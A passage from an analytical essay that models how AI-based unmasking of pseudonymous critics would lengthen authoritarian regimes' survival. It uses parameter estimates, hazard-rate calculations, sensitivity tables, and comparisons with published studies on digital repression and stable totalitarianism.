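| r, authors linked or who believe they could be | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
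| d, authors who fall silent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| k, dependence of uprisings on this speech | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Cut in the popular hazard | 1.8% | 0.9% | 30% |

The right value of c varies greatly between countries. It would be 0.05 and 0.9 for the two hypothetical governments described at the start, and 0.5 is roughly halfway between them.

For r, the LinkedIn test by Lermen and colleagues suggests 27% to 45% in very large candidate pools. Their similar projection from the split Reddit accounts gave about 35% for a million candidates, though they warned that it has large margins of error. People in hiding reveal less than the people in these tests, so 0.3 seems more reasonable than 0.4. The estimate is no lower than 0.3 because governments hold records that the researchers lacked and newer models are better at the task. If a government convinced every critic that it could find them, r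 would be 1 whatever the true figure, and the revised cut would rise from 0.9% to 3%.

The value of d is 30%, the top of the earlier 10% to 30% range, because dictatorships punish speech more harshly than the places where researchers measured d. The pessimistic value of 0.6 is well above anything researchers have measured. It also depends on the silence lasting for years, whereas the drop in posting in South Korea was short-lived.

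We have the least evidence about k. Protesters in Leipzig, Nepal, Morocco and China all found ways to gather without long-lived pseudonyms, which suggests a low value. The Russian study of VK suggests a higher one. It found that 10% more use of the network made a protest 4.6% more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%. If the same figures applied to pseudonymous speech, k would be between about 0.5 and 2. They probably don't, because VK's users mostly went by their real names and used the network for every kind of coordination. The pessimistic value of 0.7 would suit a country where a pseudonymous forum is almost the only place to organise.

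The four pessimistic values are unlikely to all occur together, but they are not independent. Where critics can speak only on one foreign platform, for example, both c and k are high.

### How much longer a regime would last

Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, and popular pressure accounts for 40% of that risk, or 2 percentage points. The pessimistic cut reduces those 2 points to 1.4 and the total to 4.4%. The regime's average lifespan then rises from 20 years to about 22.7, and its chance of lasting a century rises from 0.6% to 1.1%.

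With the revised values, the hazard falls only to 4.98%. The average lifespan grows by about 26 days, and the chance of lasting a century stays at 0.6%.

The real hazard is probably a little lower than 5%. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, excluding regimes overthrown by foreign armies, and puts the rate at 3.8% a year. The earlier figure of about 3% was lower because it was calculated as if all 91 dictatorships had existed for the whole period. At 3.8%, the pessimistic cut lengthens a regime's average lifespan from 26.3 years to 29.9 and raises its chance of lasting a century from 2.1% to 3.3%. The revised cut adds about five weeks to the average lifespan.

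The 40% share is generous. Frantz and colleagues found that protests toppled 23% of the regimes that fell and that elections ended about as many. Many of those elections took place during mass protests, so popular pressure could account for between 23% and about 46% of collapses. Popular pressure still brings down governments. Bangladesh's 2024 uprising led in February 2026 to the country's first credible national election in almost two decades, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups.

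The calculation holds the other 3 points of hazard fixed, although large crowds can also persuade generals to abandon a ruler. If silence reduced the whole 5% by the same proportion as the popular part, the pessimistic cut would lower it to 3.5%, giving an average lifespan of 28.6 years and a 2.8% chance of lasting a century. The revised cut would add about two months to the average lifespan.

That is an upper limit, because some officers seize power for reasons unrelated to what the public says. Gorokhovskaia, Grothe and Slipowitz report that armed men stormed the election commission's office and destroyed the ballots in Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that research on digital repression has mostly studied the general public rather than insiders.

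A regime's fall also doesn't necessarily end authoritarian rule. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) found that about half of autocratic regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If the other half lead to democracy, a country with a 5% regime hazard stays under authoritarian rule for 40 years on average. The pessimistic cut would extend that to about 45 years. The extension would be longer if uprisings lead to democracy more often than coups do, because unmasking would prevent uprisings rather than coups.

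### If other technologies have already made the regime safer

The same cut can matter much more to a regime that has few other ways to fall. If technology had already dealt with coups, succession and foreign threats, the only remaining hazard might be a 1% chance each year of falling to popular opposition. The pessimistic cut would reduce this to 0.7% and raise the regime's chance of lasting a century from about 37% to 50%.

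The cut removes 30% of the total hazard here, compared with only 12% in the earlier case, where most of the danger came from other sources. The regime also had a fair chance of lasting a century to begin with, so a moderate improvement adds many percentage points to that chance. A regime with a 5% hazard will almost certainly fall within a century with or without unmasking.

The gain shrinks again if the hazard is lower still. This table assumes that all the hazard is popular and applies the pessimistic cut:

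| Yearly hazard before the cut | Chance of lasting a century before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 2 |
| 2% | 13% | 24% | 11 |
| 1% | 37% | 50% | 13 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 70% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 93% | 3 |

In the 1% example, the revised cut in the hazard raises a regime's chance of lasting a century by only 0.3 percentage points, from 36.6% to 36.9%. This example is close to the worst case, because the increase is largest at a hazard of about 1.2%.

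A serious objection to the 1% example is that automated soldiers and police would protect a ruler from crowds as well as from coups, so the popular hazard would be far below 1%. Unmasking would then add almost nothing, as in the table's bottom row.

The example applies only if the ruler is safe from rivals within the regime but still vulnerable to the public. This could happen for a time if monitoring of officials improved before machines could replace the police. A ruler might know what every general was saying but still need thousands of young men to fire on a crowd. If this period lasted ten years, the pessimistic cut would raise the regime's chance of surviving it from about 90% to 93%.

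An annual hazard of 0.7% would not amount to lock-in either. At that rate, a regime has about one chance in 1,100 of lasting a thousand years, compared with about one in 23,000 at 1%.

### Three kinds of government

The effect depends heavily on what a government can already do. These cases all start from the 5% hazard with a 40% popular share, so that only the four inputs differ:

| Government | c | r | d | k | Cut in the popular hazard | Added to average lifespan |
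|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full real-name control | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16% | 5 days |
| Weak autocracy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9% | 3 months |

A government with full real-name control gains little because it already knows who most of its critics are. Its records of what people wrote under known names raise r slightly, but the remaining critics have already accepted a lot of risk, so d is probably low.

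In a weak autocracy, such as Egypt before 2011, critics would lose more protection, and perhaps one of the few places they had to organise. Even so, three months is a small addition to twenty years. The three months could also be an overestimate, because a government that can't find its critics may be too disorganised to punish them.

In a backsliding democracy, opponents can still vote the government out, so the measure should instead be whether they stop the decline before democracy breaks down. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, finds that this is rare, with nine cases, or 11%, between 1900 and 2023.

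Most opponents in a democracy speak under their own names, so k might be only 0.05. With c at 0.7, r at 0.3 and d at 0.2, the model gives a cut of 0.2%. If the chance of escape fell in proportion, it would go from 11% to 10.98%, which is about one extra breakdown in 4,300 attempts. But k could be much higher, perhaps 0.5, if voters learn about the worst abuses mainly through leaks from officials who fear for their jobs. There would then be about one extra breakdown in 430 attempts.

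These values may change as a democracy declines. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, the legislature's power to constrain the US president fell by a third in 2025, on the institute's scale, while elections remained stable. The report also finds that 41% of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 9% in 2005. Lucaccini (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, finds that democracies generally hold back from digital repression but behave much like autocracies under illiberal leaders. For a democracy under such leaders, the values for a weak autocracy might be the better guide.

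### If unmasking provokes people

So far d has been positive, meaning that people who fear identification speak less. It could also be negative. In Saudi Arabia, followers of imprisoned critics became more critical, and some Polish dissidents protested partly because the police were watching them. Frantz and colleagues note that indiscriminate repression in particular can strengthen the opposition. They expect digital surveillance to avoid this by targeting people more precisely, but that advantage disappears if many of the names are wrong.

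Suppose people who learn that the state can identify them speak 20% more, so that d is −0.2. With the revised values for the other inputs, the popular hazard rises by 0.6% and the regime's average lifespan falls by about 17 days. With the pessimistic values, it falls by about nine months, because those values make the regime's survival more sensitive to any change in speech, whether a decrease or an increase.

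Defiance might also stop a government from adopting the technology. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, simulated a government that learns by trial and error how to treat 100,000 citizens. Each citizen has a desired level of dissent and a level of boldness, which is how much they value expressing that dissent compared with avoiding punishment. In each round, the government makes a small random change to how much dissent it tolerates, how closely it watches or how harshly it punishes. It keeps the change if this reduces the combined burden of dissent and of punishing people.

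When citizens were timid, the government usually ended up suppressing nearly all dissent, and by then it had to punish hardly anyone. When they were bold enough and their desire to dissent was moderate, it usually ended up tolerating nearly everything, because punishing so many people was too burdensome. Daymude and colleagues compare this with China's Green Dam, a filtering program that the government postponed after a public outcry in 2009. The program later returned in a modified form, so the outcry only delayed it.

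The simulated government can't fall, so the simulation can't show how defiance affects a regime's survival. The simulated government can also threaten terrible punishments at no cost as long as everyone obeys, whereas a real government must pay for police and prisons to make its threats believable.

AI might also increase the other parts of the hazard. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that autonomous systems have neither loyalty to a regime nor fear of it. A 0.6% rise in the non-popular hazard, from 3% to 3.018% a year, would be enough to cancel the revised cut.

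### Which input matters most

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so the most important is the one with the widest range of plausible values. This table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their revised values:

| Input | Low value | Cut | High value | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| r | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| d | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 1.8% |
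| k | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 3.2% |

The result is most sensitive to k, the dependence of uprisings on pseudonymous speech, which is also the hardest parameter to measure. Researchers can estimate c for a particular country from its laws and the platforms its critics use, and they can measure r and d in experiments. They would need many uprisings that differed in how freely people could use pseudonyms to measure k directly, but protests toppled only about nine regimes between 2001 and 2017, according to figures from Frantz and colleagues.

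A regime's starting hazard affects its chance of lasting a century even more than k does. With no unmasking, reducing that hazard from 5% to 1% raises the chance from 0.6% to 37%. No plausible change in the four inputs has nearly as large an effect.

### Why multiplying can mislead

In the formula, silence is proportional to the chance of identification, so doubling r doubles the number of people who fall silent. Daymude and colleagues show why a person might instead stop dissenting all at once. In one version of their model, the government punishes all the dissent it observes equally harshly, so a person's best choice is either to say everything they want or to say only what the government tolerates.

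For example, suppose a government tolerates no dissent and the severity of punishment is 1. Someone with a boldness of 2 who wants to express dissent at a level of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, will speak freely as long as surveillance is below two-thirds. Raising surveillance from 20% to 60% has no effect on this person, while raising it from 60% to 70% silences them completely, and the formula would get both changes wrong. Raising it beyond 70% has no further effect.

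Uprisings can have similar tipping points, as Granovetter's example of the square showed. With the revised values, unmasking removes 4.5% of important pseudonymous speech. In the formula, this makes every potential uprising 0.9% less likely. If instead one potential uprising in twenty were so finely balanced that losing this speech would stop it, and the other nineteen were unaffected, the overall reduction would be 5%. If only one in a hundred were that finely balanced, the reduction would be 1%, close to the formula's answer, but unmasking would still decide the outcome in the country where that uprising was about to happen.

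An average effect of a few weeks could therefore mean that most regimes last no longer and a few last decades longer. Nobody can tell in advance which regimes those few are because, as Kuran argued, people near a tipping point hide their views.

Unrest can also cause more unrest later. In the Chinese data of Beraja and colleagues, a rise in unrest of one standard deviation was followed by unrest 0.3 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. If the earlier unrest causes all of that increase, preventing some now also prevents some later, and a lasting 0.9% cut would grow to about 1.3%. But some of the increase probably comes from grievances that last for months. People whose first protest fails can also try again, which makes the long-run effect smaller.

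A further problem is that governments and their opponents react to each other. Dragu and Lupu (2022) model this with game theory in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* A government decides how much to spend on preventing opposition from forming by predicting what its opponents will do, and the opponents plan by predicting what the government will do. Dragu and Lupu conclude that better technology leads authoritarian governments to do more preventive repression.

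Their example is Egypt, where the government that took power after the Arab Spring learned from Mubarak's weakness and built up surveillance and censorship. They suggest this may partly explain why the country had seen no comparable protest movement in the decade since. A marginal effect holds such reactions fixed, but a government that found unmasking cheap might hire more police to act on the names. Its opponents might move to private groups, which would reduce both r and k.

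### How the estimate compares with published figures

The closest measurements are of broader kinds of repression. Frantz and colleagues combined experts' ratings of six practices into a single score. A one-unit increase in the score, slightly more than a standard deviation, reduced a dictatorship's chance of facing a protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so this is a relative reduction of about 7% to 10%.

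The pessimistic cut of 30% looks too high, because it is three to four times the effect of a one-unit increase in all six practices, and unmasking is only one tool. The comparison isn't exact, because the study counted protests of 50 or more people, most of which don't threaten a regime. A government could also increase its repression by more than one unit.

The study of facial recognition in China found a larger effect, about a quarter, close to the pessimistic cut. But cameras also identify people who have never posted anything.

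Frantz and colleagues also found that dictatorships scoring one unit higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%. That would be a fall of about a third, far larger than the fall in the total hazard even in the pessimistic case. But the result was not statistically significant under other standard methods, and a regime's risk of collapse hardly changed when it increased its digital repression. The revised estimate for unmasking, a fall of about 0.02 percentage points, is much too small for data on 41 collapses to confirm or rule out.

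Forecasts of permanent dictatorship rely on guesswork too. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%.

Unmasking would mainly affect the chance of success. If that chance rose by the same proportion as the popular hazard fell, the revised cut would add about one chance in 36,000 to the total, and the pessimistic cut about one in 1,100. Both figures are probably too high, because a would-be permanent ruler must also overpower rival states, and silencing critics at home helps little with that.

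80,000 Hours quotes the conditions Caplan attaches to the 5% forecast of a lasting world totalitarian government. Caplan lowers the chance to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25%, or 250 times as much, if the number falls to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, the estimate becomes 3% if parents can choose freely and 10% if governments regulate the screening extensively. None of the quoted odds deals with surveillance.
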